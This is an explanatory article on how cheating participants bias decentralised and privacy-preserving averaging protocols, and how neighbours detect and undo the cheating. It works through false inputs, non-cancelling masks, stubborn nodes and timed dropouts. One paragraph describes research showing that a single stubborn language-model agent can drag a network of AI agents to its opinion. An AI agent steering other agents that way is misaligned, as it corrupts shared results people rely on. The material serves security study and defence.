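# Malicious participants in decentralised averaging: how one cheating user can bias the result and how cheating is detected

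## How a group computes an average without a trusted centre

In decentralised averaging, many people or machines each hold a private number and find the mean of those numbers by exchanging messages, without a central party that collects the data. In the private versions of the method, each participant first hides its number with random noise, and the participants arrange the noise so that most of it cancels out in the final mean. This works as long as everyone does the arithmetic as agreed. A participant can cheat by reporting a false value, adding noise that does not cancel or breaking the update rule. Because the noise hides false numbers as well as true ones, the others see only a mean that looks normal. Researchers in cryptography and machine learning have studied how far such a cheater can shift the result, and how the others can detect the cheating without revealing anyone's number.

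Many statistics can be computed from averages. The share of people in a health survey who have some illness is an average of zeros and ones. Ridge regression, a standard form of linear regression, also needs only averages. To fit blood pressure to age and weight without a constant term, an analyst needs five averages over the population: age times pressure, weight times pressure, age squared, weight squared, and age times weight. A closed formula gives the coefficients from these five, so the analyst doesn't need anyone's individual record. Regression is one of the two motivating examples in *An accurate, scalable and verifiable protocol for federated differentially private averaging* (Sabater, Bellet and Ramon, 2022). The other is federated learning, which trains a shared model in rounds. In each round, every user computes an update from their own data, and the average of the updates becomes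 the next model.

Data owners often have good reason not to pool their data. Hospitals and private companies may keep theirs private because of the law or competitors, as Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon (2025) point out in *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation*. Ordinary federated learning helps only partly, since a central server still receives every update, and an update can reveal a good deal about the data used to compute it.

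### Gossip averaging

The basic tool is gossip averaging, in which neighbours in a network repeatedly replace their values with their mean until every node holds the overall average. Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues analysed it for networks of any shape in *Randomized Gossip Algorithms* (2006). Their toy example is a field of sensors that all measure one temperature, each with its own random error. The mean of the readings is the best estimate, but each sensor has only enough energy to send a few short messages to nearby sensors.

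Take four users, A, B, C and D, connected in a ring so that each can talk to two neighbours. Their values add up to 1.8, so the average is 0.45.

| Step | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.80 |
| A and B average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.80 |
| C and D average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| B and C average | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
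| D and A average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.80 |

The sum in the last column never changes, and the method depends on this. When two users with values x and y average them, each ends up with (x + y)/2, so their sum is still x + y. If all four users end up with the same number, it must therefore be 1.8/4 = 0.45, the average of their starting values. Boyd and colleagues require every step to preserve the sum and to leave the values unchanged once they are all equal.

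The exchanges in the table happen to be in an order that reaches the average exactly. In the real algorithm, a random user picks a random neighbour and the two average their values, so the values approach 0.45 but may not reach it exactly. The speed depends on the shape of the network, which determines the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix describing the expected effect of one exchange. For this ring of four, the eigenvalue is 3/4, so the expected squared distance from the true average shrinks by at least a quarter with each exchange. After twenty exchanges, at most about 0.3 per cent of it is left.

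Nothing in the procedure forces participants to follow it. If D had recorded 0.90 instead of 0.45 in the last step, the sum would have become 2.25, and the group would have settled at 0.5625 just as smoothly.

Plain gossip also gives no privacy. In the first exchange A has to tell B that it holds 0.10.

### What it costs to hide a value with noise

The usual yardstick for privacy here is differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one person's value barely changes the probabilities of what comes out. Take any two sets of values X and X′ that differ in one person's entry. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of possible outputs,

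Pr[M(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ O] + δ.

A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so changing one person's value can make any outcome at most about 10.5 per cent more likely, apart from the small allowance δ. In a decentralised protocol, "output" has to cover everything an adversary sees, including messages, not just the final average.

A procedure reaches this guarantee by adding random noise, and who adds it matters. In the central version, a trusted curator collects the true values, averages them and adds noise once, to the average. Local differential privacy has no curator, so each user randomises their own report enough to be protected without help from others.

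The local version is much less accurate. If values lie between 0 and 1, one person can move the average of n values by at most 1/n, so the curator needs to add noise of size only s/n, where s is the size needed to hide a single value. In the local version, each user must add noise of size s. Averaging the n reports reduces the noise only to s/√n, so the local error is √n times the curator's. For Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, Sabater and colleagues (2025) give the curator's mean squared error as 2 ln(1.25/δ)/(ε²n²) and the local one as n times that.

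*Hiding in the Crowd* (Dellenbach, Bellet and Ramon, 2018) gives an example with 10,000 users, values spread over an interval of length 1 and ε = 0.1. If each user adds Laplace noise locally, the average has a typical error of about 0.14. If a curator adds the Laplace noise instead, the typical error is about 0.0014.

The same loss occurs in machine learning. Sabater, Bellet and Ramon trained a simple classifier on housing data split among 10,000 simulated users, each with one or two records. With local noise, the classifier learned nothing useful. With their own protocol, it was nearly as accurate as with a trusted aggregator, even though they set the protocol's noise assuming that only half of the users were honest and stayed to the end.

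### Masks that cancel

That protocol is GOPA, short for "gossip noise for private averaging". It gets close to the curator's accuracy by using two kinds of noise. The first is a cancelling mask, a random number that one user adds and a partner subtracts. The second is independent noise, which each user adds alone and which stays in the result. The 2018 version by Dellenbach and colleagues used only the masks and aimed for the exact average, which rules out differential privacy because an exact answer has no randomness. The 2022 version uses both kinds.

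The protocol runs as follows. Each pair of neighbours u and v draws a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero; u adds it and v subtracts it. Each user u then draws its own independent noise η_u, also Gaussian, and publishes

X̂_u = X_u + (the sum of Δ_uv over all neighbours v) + η_u, where Δ_vu = −Δ_uv.

Here X_u is the private value and Δ_uv the mask that u shares with v. With three users, each pair of whom shares a mask, it might go like this (the independent noise is far too small for real protection, to keep the sums readable):

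| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private value | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Mask shared by A and B | +3.10 | −3.10 | | 0 |
| Mask shared by A and C | +0.80 | | −0.80 | 0 |
| Mask shared by B and C | | −1.40 | +1.40 | 0 |
| Independent noise | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Published value | 4.15 | −3.62 | 1.03 | 1.56 |

The published numbers are very different from the private ones, but their mean is 0.52, close to the true mean of 0.50. The masks cancel in the sum, so the difference of 0.02 is the mean of the three independent noises.

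The last phase is averaging. The users can send their published values to an untrusted server or average them among themselves by gossip. Gossiping in the open does no harm because the numbers passed between neighbours are already protected.

The cancelling masks hide each user's value in the number that user publishes. Without the independent noise, someone who knew all but one of the values could work out the last one from the published average by subtraction.

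Because the masks largely hide individual values, the independent noise can be small. With 10,000 honest users, ε = 0.1 and δ of one in ten million, the formulas of Sabater and colleagues (2022) give a standard deviation of about 0.6 per user, which produces an error of about 0.006 in the average. With local Gaussian noise alone, each user would need a standard deviation of about 60.

The masks are much larger, and their size depends on who shares masks with whom. If every pair of users shares one, a standard deviation of 1.7 per mask is enough. In the worst case, where the users form a single long chain, it has to be above 9,000. In practice, each user picks 20 others at random and so ends up with about 40 partners. Simulations of this arrangement give a standard deviation of about 34 per mask, and 40 such masks added together have a standard deviation of over 200. A user whose true value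 lies between 0 and 1 may therefore easily publish 150 or −300, and nobody can tell from the number alone whether the user computed it honestly.

If a user drops out after agreeing on masks but before publishing, the masks it shared with its partners no longer cancel. Each partner can reveal the mask it shared with that user so that the group can subtract it. If a few masks are never revealed, the estimate becomes noisier but not biased, because the masks have mean zero and limited variance.

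### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation, an older and more widely used relative of this idea, is a protocol in which a server learns only the sum of the users' values. Here too each pair of users shares a mask that one adds and the other subtracts, but they draw it uniformly from a huge range of whole numbers and do all sums modulo the size of that range, so totals wrap around as on a clock face. A value plus such a mask is equally likely to be any number in the range, so on its own it reveals nothing about the value. However, a single leftover mask makes the total uniformly random too, and therefore useless. The scheme that Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017 also requires all pairs of users to exchange messages, about 50 million pairs for 10,000 users, and Sabater and colleagues (2022) judge this kind of communication hardly feasible beyond a few hundred or a few thousand participants.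 They note that Bell and colleagues reduced it in 2020, so that the number of messages per user grows only logarithmically with the number of users, but with weaker guarantees when users collude. Because secure aggregation reveals the exact sum, differential privacy still requires added noise.

### Who the participants may be

Cryptographers classify participants by how they behave. An honest-but-curious (or "semi-honest") participant follows the protocol but tries to learn others' values from what it sees. A malicious participant may deviate from the protocol in any way, such as by sending wrong numbers or deliberately dropping out when this would disrupt the computation. Malicious participants may also collude by sharing what they know and following a common plan, and cryptographers usually treat them as a single adversary. According to *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and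 Lindell, 2009), a secure protocol must prevent such a coalition from learning more than it should or making the result incorrect.

In the three-user table, B and C together know both of A's masks. If they collude, they can subtract 3.10 and 0.80 from the published 4.15 to get 0.25, which is A's value plus its independent noise. In a large group, that noise is far too weak to hide one person, so GOPA's privacy depends on the masks that honest users share with each other. Sabater and colleagues (2022) prove that the privacy guarantee holds as long as these masks are large enough and link all the honest users into one connected network. Picking partners at random makes such a network very likely, even if half the users are malicious.

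That proof shows that honest users' values stay protected whatever the malicious participants send, as long as the number of malicious participants stays within a limit. It does not protect the accuracy of the average, because the error is calculated on the assumption that every published number follows the formula.

Some protocols don't address cheating. Sabater and colleagues (2025), for instance, propose INCA, in which each user cancels its own noise over a series of messages instead of sharing masks with partners. They allow for eavesdroppers, colluders and users who drop out, but assume that everyone follows the rules.

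### What a correct average is

In *Secure Multiparty Computation*, a survey of methods for computing jointly on private data, Lindell names privacy and correctness as two basic requirements. He defines correctness as each party receiving its correct output.

In GOPA, the correct output includes the independent noise, so it differs from the exact mean. Sabater and colleagues (2022) define correctness through conditions on each user's contribution. The published value must be the sum that the formula prescribes, and the two halves of every mask must be exact opposites. The independent noise must come from the agreed Gaussian distribution. The private value must be a valid input, which in the basic setting is a number between 0 and 1. If every contribution meets these conditions, the average is correct, and users prove cryptographically that theirs do. GOPA leaves out any contribution that fails,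 so the result is the correct average of the remaining users. The masks don't have to be properly random, because cheaters who pick strange masks weaken only their own privacy, and the average stays the same as long as the masks cancel and are not extremely large.

An input can be valid but false. Suppose the group is averaging incomes, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and someone whose income is 0.3 enters 0.9 and then follows every step correctly. The result is still correct by the definition above, because it is the average of the inputs supplied, but with n users the lie has raised it by 0.6/n. Sabater (2022), in *Private Averaging with Untrusted Parties*, a workshop talk on GOPA, acknowledges this and adds that a trusted curator would have the same problem. A curator who receives 0.9 can check that it is in the permitted range, ask for a certificate from an independent source, or compare it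 with what the same person reported last year. If these checks find nothing wrong, the curator includes 0.9 in the average.

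## The ways one participant can shift the average

Most other ways of cheating shift the average by the same arithmetic as the false income. Honest averaging keeps the group's total constant, whether the users gossip or add up published numbers. If a participant adds an extra amount d to the total once, at any stage, the result becomes (total + d)/n, which is d/n too high. A negative d lowers the result. The attacks differ mainly in how large d can be before it looks odd, and in whether the cheater can add it more than once. The main exception is a gossip participant that never updates its value, because it can eventually pull everyone else to that value, however large the group is.

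### False inputs

When every input has to lie between 0 and 1, one false input can shift the average by at most 1/n. The shift is largest when someone whose true value is 0 enters 1, or the reverse. Among 10,000 users, the limit is 0.0001, so it takes 100 colluding liars to shift the average by 0.01.

In a weighted average, a dishonest participant can falsify its weight as well as its value. Suppose 100 clinics average the share of their patients who have some illness, weighting each clinic by its size. Ninety-nine of them have weight 1 and an average share of 0.2. If the last clinic falsely enters a share of 1, also with weight 1, the result is 0.208. If it also claims a weight of 101, the result is about 0.60, even though the share it entered is still in the permitted range. Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*,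 a doctoral thesis from the University of Siena, counts false weights as a form of data falsification.

### Falsified measurements in sensor networks

Kallas also works out what false data can do when inputs have no fixed range. One application is radio, where unlicensed devices may use a frequency band only while its licensed owner is silent. The devices measure the signal and decide together whether the band is free. A greedy device can falsely report that the band is busy and then have it to itself. Other attackers want the group to transmit while the owner is using the band, and some devices send wrong reports because they are faulty.

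In the model, each measurement follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Its centre is −μ in one state of the world and +μ in the other. The sensors find the average of their measurements by repeatedly moving towards their neighbours' values, and they decide by its sign. The attacker knows the true state and replaces n_A of the n measurements with a number Δ of the opposite sign. When the true state is the negative one, the network therefore converges to

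average = (sum of the honest measurements)/n + n_A·Δ/n.

With 20 sensors, two false measurements and μ = 2.5, the 18 honest sensors contribute about −2.25 to the average and the false measurements contribute Δ/10, so the attack usually succeeds once Δ exceeds 22.5. At Δ = 27 the average is around +0.45, and the formula gives a wrong decision about 98 per cent of the time. Kallas notes that the attacker always succeeds if there is no limit on Δ.

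A centre that collected all the measurements could easily detect two values of 27 among 18 values near −2.5. In a network, each sensor at first has only its own measurement. Kallas has every sensor discard its measurement if it is further from zero than some threshold, and then only listen to the others. In the example above, a threshold of 17.5 makes errors very rare. But an attacker who expects this will keep Δ just below the threshold, and a very low threshold would also discard honest measurements.

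Kallas models this as a game in which the attacker chooses Δ and the network chooses the threshold, and simulates how often the network decides wrongly when both play their best strategies. With 20 sensors and μ = 1, the error rate is 1.76 per cent if each measurement has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and 10.97 per cent if that chance is 20 per cent. Without an attack, it would be about four in a million. The defence also works only if the attacker corrupts a sensor's measurements and not the sensor itself, since a cheating sensor would never discard its own false measurement.

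### Noise and masks among 10,000 users

In GOPA, limiting the range of inputs is not enough, because a cheater can also falsify its masks and independent noise. How much this matters depends on the size of the honest noise.

Suppose there are n = 10,000 users with inputs between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1. Sabater and colleagues set the standard deviation of each user's independent noise at c/(ε√n), where c² is just above 2 ln(1.25/δ′) and δ′ is the privacy parameter that a trusted curator would achieve with the same total noise. If δ′ = 1/n², or one in a hundred million, c is about 6.11. The standard deviation of the noise is then about 0.61 for each user and 0.61/√10,000, or about 0.0061, for the average. A single false input between 0 and 1 can shift the average by at most 0.0001, about one-sixtieth of the standard deviation of the noise in the average.

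**Chosen noise.** A cheater can choose its independent noise instead of drawing it at random. Setting the noise six standard deviations above zero, at about 3.66, shifts the average by 0.00037. A random draw is that high only about once in a billion times, so anyone who saw the number would suspect it. If 1,000 colluding users each set their noise one standard deviation above zero, no single value looks unusual, but together they raise the average by about 0.061, ten times the error from honest noise. If no one limits the noise, even one user can shift the average by any amount.

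The masks leave more room to cheat because each has a standard deviation of 34.7 when users have about 40 partners. After a cheater and an honest partner agree on a mask, the partner subtracts it, but the cheater adds a different number. The two no longer cancel, so the difference e stays in the total and shifts the average by e/n. A difference of three standard deviations, about 104, shifts the average by 0.0104, which is larger than the typical error from all users' independent noise combined.

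A cheater can bias the average without inventing any numbers, by leaving out some of its masks and using the rest correctly. If it has 40 masks and omits each one that would raise its published value, it lowers the average by about 0.055 in expectation. Its published value is then around −550, which doesn't expose it, because more than a hundred of 10,000 honest users would publish a value at least that far from zero.

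A cheater who publishes last can choose the average by calculating, from everyone else's published numbers, which number will produce it. With 10,000 participants, subtracting 500 from the cheater's honest number turns 0.50 into 0.45. Publishing a million would move the average by about 100, which everyone would notice, but the basic formula doesn't prevent it. Local differential privacy, which uses no masks, also lets cheaters report more extreme values without standing out, because honest reports already spread far beyond the range of the true values.

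### Altering a value during gossip

In gossip, a cheater can enter a true value and tamper with it later, as D did in the ring of four users by recording 0.90 instead of 0.45. The timing makes no difference, because later exchanges spread the extra amount over the group without removing any of it.

Gossip also lets the cheater shift the average repeatedly. If D adds 0.02 after each of 50 exchanges, it raises the average by 50 × 0.02/4 = 0.25. In general, k additions of d shift the average by kd/n, which can grow without limit as the exchanges continue. Kallas calls such tampering a consensus disruption attack and considers it easier to detect than false starting data. Unlike a false starting value, each alteration breaks a rule that a neighbour could in principle check.

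A careful cheater may tamper only some of the time. In the model from *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025), malicious participants choose how likely they are to attack at each step and which value to send, within fixed bounds. They can also coordinate their timing. The analysis makes no assumption about what they send between attacks, so it gives upper limits on their influence rather than typical values.

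### A participant that never updates

Keeping the same value forever may be both the simplest and the most damaging thing a gossip participant can do. Suppose A, B and C hold 0 and D holds 1, again in a ring, so the true average is 0.25. A, B and C update honestly, but D takes part in every exchange without ever changing its value.

| Step | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
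| D and A exchange | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.50 |
| A and B exchange | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1.50 |
| D and C exchange | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.00 |
| B and C exchange | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 | 2.00 |

The sum grows each time D meets someone, because the neighbour moves halfway towards 1 while D stays at 1. With randomly chosen exchanges, the expected average of the three honest users is about 0.55 after ten exchanges and 0.99 after sixty, and their values eventually settle at 1. They can't settle lower, because an honest user with the lowest value in the group stops changing only if all its neighbours hold that value too. Their neighbours must then hold it as well, and so on through the network to D, so the lowest value must be D's value of 1.

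Ben-Ameur, Bianchi and Jakubowicz (2013), in *Robust Consensus in Distributed Networks using Total Variation*, prove this for networks in which all users update at once by taking weighted averages. Let W_R contain the weights that honest users give each other and W_S the weights they give to "stubborn" participants, whose fixed values are x_S. If every honest user has a path to some stubborn one, the honest users' values converge to

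x_∞ = (I − W_R)⁻¹ W_S x_S,

where I is the identity matrix. The honest users' starting values don't appear in the formula at all. Each user's weights add up to 1, so with one stubborn participant the formula gives every honest user exactly that participant's value. With several who disagree, each honest user ends up with its own mixture of their values, and the group may never agree.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) restate the result in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* for networks of AI agents that discuss a question and revise their opinions. They point out that the stubborn agent needs no special reputation, because neighbours who give it little weight still end up adopting its opinion, only more slowly.

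In a large group, that delay limits the bias if users stop once their values are close. Suppose a random pair of 10,000 users exchanges values at each step. Honest users would need about 138,000 exchanges to shrink their expected squared distance from the average to a millionth of its starting value. Each user takes part in about 28 of these. A stubborn participant at 1, surrounded by users at 0, adds at most 0.5 to the honest users' total each time, or about 14 altogether. If the group stops then, the average has moved by about 0.0014. This is 14 times the limit for a false input but far less than a takeover, which would need tens of millions of exchanges. A group that gossips continuously, as sensors might, isn't protected in this way because it never stops.

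Honest users can also change how they average. Ben-Ameur and colleagues propose rules that limit each neighbour's pull on a user to λ, however extreme the neighbour's value is. They prove that if all the stubborn participants hold the same value and can reach everyone directly, the honest users still agree, and their result differs from the honest average by at most λ times the number of stubborn participants. In a simulation with λ = 0.05 and 99 participants, one of them stubborn and fixed at 10, the honest average was 0.1284 and the honest users settled at 0.1784. Ordinary gossip would have taken them to 10. If λ is too small, however, the group may not agree even without stubborn participants, as happened in a test with λ = 0.005.

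Another option is for each user to keep giving some weight to its own starting value. Abedini and colleagues show that one stubborn agent then controls only a share of the final mean. If all users communicate directly and weight each other equally, this share shrinks towards zero as the group grows. It doesn't shrink if the attacker is at the centre of a star-shaped network, where all messages pass through it. Their experiments with language-model agents fit this model closely. The drawback for averaging is that the users never fully agree on one number.

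### Telling neighbours different things

A participant can also report different values to different neighbours. Researchers on networked control often treat this as a separate kind of fault. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) uses "malicious" only for agents that break the update rule but send all their neighbours the same value. It lists Byzantine agents separately. These are usually defined as agents that may also send conflicting values.

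Suppose D holds x but tells a neighbour that it holds x + e. The neighbour averages with the false value and ends up e/2 too high. If D then updates from its real value, as an honest user would, the total rises by e/2 and the average by e/(2n). The effects of several such lies add up, so opposite lies to two neighbours cancel out. The arithmetic looks correct to each neighbour, given what D told it, so the neighbours can discover the lie only by comparing what they heard.

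D can prevent the honest users from ever agreeing by permanently reporting different values to its two neighbours. In the ring, if D always tells A that it holds 1 and C that it holds 0, and the honest users update at the same time, they settle at 0.75 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.25 for C. Each value is the mean of the two values that user receives from its neighbours, so further updates don't change it.

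When users publish masked values for others to add up, a cheater can send one value to half the group and a different one to the other half, so that the two halves compute different averages. Posting every value where all users can read the same copy prevents this and lets anyone recompute the average without gossip.

### Quitting at a chosen moment

A participant can bias the average without sending a false number, by leaving at the right time. In plain gossip, someone who leaves takes their current value with them, which after any exchange includes part of other users' values. If the true average is m and the person leaving holds y, the remaining n − 1 users end up at m + (m − y)/(n − 1). In the original ring example, where the four values averaged 0.45, D held 0.60 after its exchange with C. If D had left then, the others would have settled at 0.40. If it had left before the first exchange,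 they would have settled at 0.50, the true average of their own three values. D could therefore choose between 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 by deciding whether and when to leave, without breaking any rule while it took part.

In GOPA, when a user with 40 partners quits, the masks they leave behind typically shift the average by about 0.022 if nobody subtracts them. Accidental dropouts do limited harm. In simulations by Sabater and colleagues with 10,000 users, GOPA was still more accurate than local noise when a few hundred users dropped out and nobody subtracted their masks. But cheaters know their own masks before they publish, so one who wants a higher average can quit only when quitting would raise it and otherwise finish normally. If nobody subtracts the masks, this raises the average by about 0.009 in expectation, and ten cheaters doing the same would raise it by about 0.09.

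If the repair works completely, quitting removes only the cheater's own value and noise, which changes the average little. But colluders can try to obstruct the repair. If two of them agree on a mask of 10,000, one can publish a value that includes it while the other quits. The average of 10,000 users is then too high by about 1, the full width of the input range, until someone subtracts the mask, and the partner who stayed has no reason to reveal it. Larger masks therefore allow a larger bias, even though masks are supposed to cancel.

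Users who drop out during the repair itself can also make the average less accurate. In *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms*, Sabater and colleagues simulated 200 users, of whom 5, 10 or 20 per cent dropped out permanently. When only one of the dropouts left during GOPA's repair round, GOPA was almost as accurate as their own protocol, INCA. When a quarter or half of them left in that round, GOPA's error rose sharply. The simulated users left at random, so cheaters who choose when to leave could do more harm than the same number of accidental dropouts.

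### Shifts and the checks they call for

For one cheater among n users, the limits are as follows. The numerical examples use the GOPA settings above.

| Attack | Largest shift | What someone would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| False input | 1/n for inputs between 0 and 1 (0.0001); no limit without a range | The input is in range; whether it is true takes outside evidence |
| Independent noise chosen, not drawn | Noise/n (0.00037 at six standard deviations); no limit if the noise has none | The noise is a random draw from the agreed distribution |
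| Mask that doesn't cancel | Leftover/n (0.0104 for three standard deviations of one mask); no limit if the leftover has none | The two halves add up to zero, and the published value includes every mask |
| Value altered during gossip | d/n per alteration, with no limit on the total | Each new value is the mean of the two values before the exchange |
| Value never updated | Everyone moves to the cheater's value | The cheater's own value changes after each exchange as the rule requires |
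| Different values told to different neighbours | e/(2n) per lie, with no limit on the total; lasting disagreement if the lies continue | All neighbours received the same value |
| Quitting at a chosen moment | In GOPA, leftover masks/n (typically 0.022), with no limit if colluders agree on huge masks; about 1/n, apart from noise, after full repair | The group has removed the quitter's masks, and no mask exceeds an agreed size |

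## Catching a cheater by checking its neighbours' arithmetic

In open gossip, a node's next value follows from the values it has just received. A neighbour who knows those values can redo the calculation and compare the answer with what the node announces.

In the same ring of four, A starts at 0.10, B at 0.50, C at 0.90 and D at 0.30, but now all the nodes update at the same time. Each node keeps half of its own value and adds a quarter of each neighbour's. D's neighbours are A and C, so D should move to 0.15 + 0.025 + 0.225 = 0.40. If D announces 0.20 instead and nobody notices, this one lie lowers the final average from 0.45 to 0.40. A has its own value and D's old one but no link to C, so it can't check D's sum until it gets C's 0.90 some other way.

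### Passing on what each node heard

In *Secure Consensus with Distributed Detection via Two-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2021), each node broadcasts its new value, the previous values of itself and all its neighbours, and its list of known cheating nodes at every step. In one of the paper's examples, a node with the value 10 receives 8, 4, 9 and 6 from its four neighbours. It broadcasts the average, 7.4, and the five numbers used to calculate it, each labelled with the node it belongs to.

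The receivers know the layout of the network up to two links away, and they look for four kinds of error:

- The list of known cheaters is wrong.
- The message names neighbours that the sender doesn't have, or leaves some out.
- It misquotes a value that the receiver knows.
- The new value doesn't follow from the quoted ones.

Any of these exposes the sender, and honest nodes then ignore it.

Checking the arithmetic alone would not catch D, because D can also misreport C's value. If D claims that C held 0.10, then 0.20 looks like the right answer. C notices the false report at once. A hears from B that C held 0.90 and from D that C held 0.10, and can't tell which of them is lying.

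Yuan and Ishii settle such conflicts by majority vote. Suppose no honest node has more than f cheating neighbours. If A has no direct link to C, at least 2f + 1 of A's neighbours must pass on C's value, so that at least f + 1 true copies outnumber at most f false ones. With only 2f copies, the vote could be a tie. With one cheater, A therefore needs three relays, but in the ring it has only two. A four-node network can meet this requirement only by linking every pair of nodes.

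Voting also guards against false accusations. When a node can't check an accusation itself, it accepts the accusation only if at least f + 1 neighbours make it, because f cheaters can't reach that number on their own.

Two cheaters who are linked to each other can each misquote the other's value, and only a node that hears both of them directly will notice. In a simpler version of the scheme, trusted mobile devices verify each accusation and report cheaters to the whole network. This version catches all the cheaters if there are at most f of them and every linked pair of nodes has at least f − 1 neighbours in common. Two colluders leave at most f − 2 other cheaters, so at least one of their common neighbours is honest. This version needs fewer links than voting, but the devices have to be trustworthy. In both versions, the honest nodes must also remain connected after they cut off the cheaters.

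A dense network can tolerate many cheaters. In a simulation with nine nodes and almost every possible link, six nodes cheated from step 3 onwards. The three honest nodes caught them at the next step and agreed on a value. Methods in which nodes ignore the neighbours with the most extreme values can tolerate at most four cheaters out of nine.

Sparse networks do worse. Yuan and Ishii scattered 100 simulated radio sensors over a square 100 units wide and ran each setting 20 times. When the cheaters broadcast a fixed value of 120, the voting scheme succeeded about as often as ordinary averaging does without cheaters. Both succeeded every time once the radio range reached about 20. When the cheaters instead misreported their neighbours' values, voting did worse than ignoring extreme values. Adding 16 relay stations with a longer range made voting succeed almost as often as the version that uses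 trusted devices.

The scheme assumes that a cheater sends the same message to all its neighbours, as it must if they all hear one radio broadcast. Like a trusted curator, the scheme can't detect a false starting value within the permitted range.

### Removing a caught node's past influence

With the 2021 scheme, honest nodes agree on a value within the range of the starting values, but it may not be their average. By the time the honest nodes catch a cheater, its earlier values have spread. *Resilient Average Consensus with Adversaries via Distributed Detection and Recovery* (Yuan and Ishii, 2024) adds a step that removes this influence, so that the honest nodes reach the exact average of their own starting values.

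To cancel its exchanges with a cheater, each node needs a running total of the values every neighbour has sent it. In the ring, suppose A and C catch D after the second update. At each step, A has given D a quarter of its own value and received a quarter of D's. D has sent the values 0.30 and 0.20, which total 0.50, so A has received a quarter of that, 0.125. A has sent 0.10 and 0.25, which total 0.35, so it has given D 0.0875. A therefore subtracts 0.125 from its value and adds back 0.0875. C does the same with its own total.

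| | A | B | C | D | Sum of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| After step 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.20 (should be 0.40) | 1.40 |
| After step 2 | 0.30 | 0.475 | 0.50 | | 1.275 |
| Running total sent so far | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 0.50 | |
| Subtract what came from D | −0.125 | | −0.125 | | |
| Add back what went to D | +0.0875 | | +0.3875 | | |
| After removal | 0.2625 | 0.475 | 0.7625 | | 1.50 |

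The sum is again 1.50, so if A, B and C continue without D, they will settle at 0.50, the average of their starting values. Some of D's influence has already reached B through A and C, but B doesn't need to correct anything, because only the sum of the three values matters. Each user needs to store only one running total per neighbour, not the history of messages.

The table uses the simpler arithmetic for networks where every link works both ways. Yuan and Ishii also allow one-way links, where a node may give to neighbours that give nothing back. Each node therefore keeps a second number, starting at 1, that it splits and passes on in the same way as its value. The value divided by this second number approaches the average. The nodes keep running totals of both numbers and correct both when they catch a cheater.

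With one-way links, a node must also be able to check the nodes it only sends to, or part of the honest total would be lost to cheaters among them. This requires a denser network than the 2021 scheme does. Unless every pair is linked, each node must receive messages from at least 2f + 1 others. Large networks can meet the conditions if they consist of layers of 2f + 1 nodes, with each node linked to every node in the neighbouring layers.

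In all the following simulations, the honest nodes reached their exact average. The five-node test used trusted verifiers, and the others used voting.

| Nodes | Cheaters | Attack | Honest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | One sends arbitrary values at step 4; the other waits until step 13 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | Misquotes a neighbour's past values | 4.8 |
| 8 | 5 | All alter their values at step 3 | 10 |
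| 14 | 2 | One fixes its value after step 3; the other waits until step 11 | 6.75 |
| 30 | 6 | Linked cheaters misquote each other from step 9 | 6.42 |

Detection depends on the links between nodes. When Yuan and Ishii removed three links from the six-node network, three of the five honest nodes could no longer verify the misquoted values, and the group failed to reach its average.

In the 14-node test, the group had almost settled at 6.385 before the second cheater attacked. That average included the cheater's starting value of 2, and it rose to 6.75 only after the other nodes caught the cheater and removed that value. If a malicious node never breaks the rule, the others don't catch it, and its starting value stays in the average.

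### Trust scores that settle over time

A node may wrongly suspect a neighbour, or trust a cheater for a while. *Trustworthy Distributed Average Consensus based on Locally Assessed Trust Evaluations* (Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García, 2023) allows for such mistakes. Each node gives each neighbour a score of 1 if it trusts the neighbour and 0 if it doesn't. When a score drops to 0, the node makes the correction shown for A and C above. If the score returns to 1, the node reverses the correction.

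The scores may change back and forth many times. Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García prove that the honest nodes still reach their exact average if they are connected to each other and the scores eventually become correct and stay correct. In a simulation with five nodes, one cheater added a random amount to its value at every step, and the scores were random until step 20. The honest nodes reached their average of 2.5 after about 30 steps. With 20 nodes, three of which cheated in the same way, the honest nodes took about 60 steps.

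The scores can come from checking the neighbours' arithmetic. For this check, each node sends its running total directly to every node up to two links away, for example with a stronger radio signal, so the nodes in between can't misreport it. A ring of four nodes is then enough to catch one cheater.

Such long-range messages are expensive, so Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García also let nodes check at random moments. This raises a new problem. After lying at step 1, D can calculate correctly at step 2 and move from 0.20 to 0.325, and someone who checks only step 2 will find nothing wrong. They therefore add a second check, based on an equation that holds for every honest node at every step:

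current value − starting value = (sum of neighbours' running totals − number of neighbours × own running total)/N,

where N is the number of nodes. In words, a node's value can change only by what it has received minus what it has given away. For D, the left side is 0.325 − 0.30 = 0.025. The right side is (0.35 + 1.55 − 2 × 0.50)/4 = 0.225. The difference, 0.20, is exactly the amount that D took out of the total at step 1. D could escape by putting the 0.20 back before anyone checks, but then the average would be right again.

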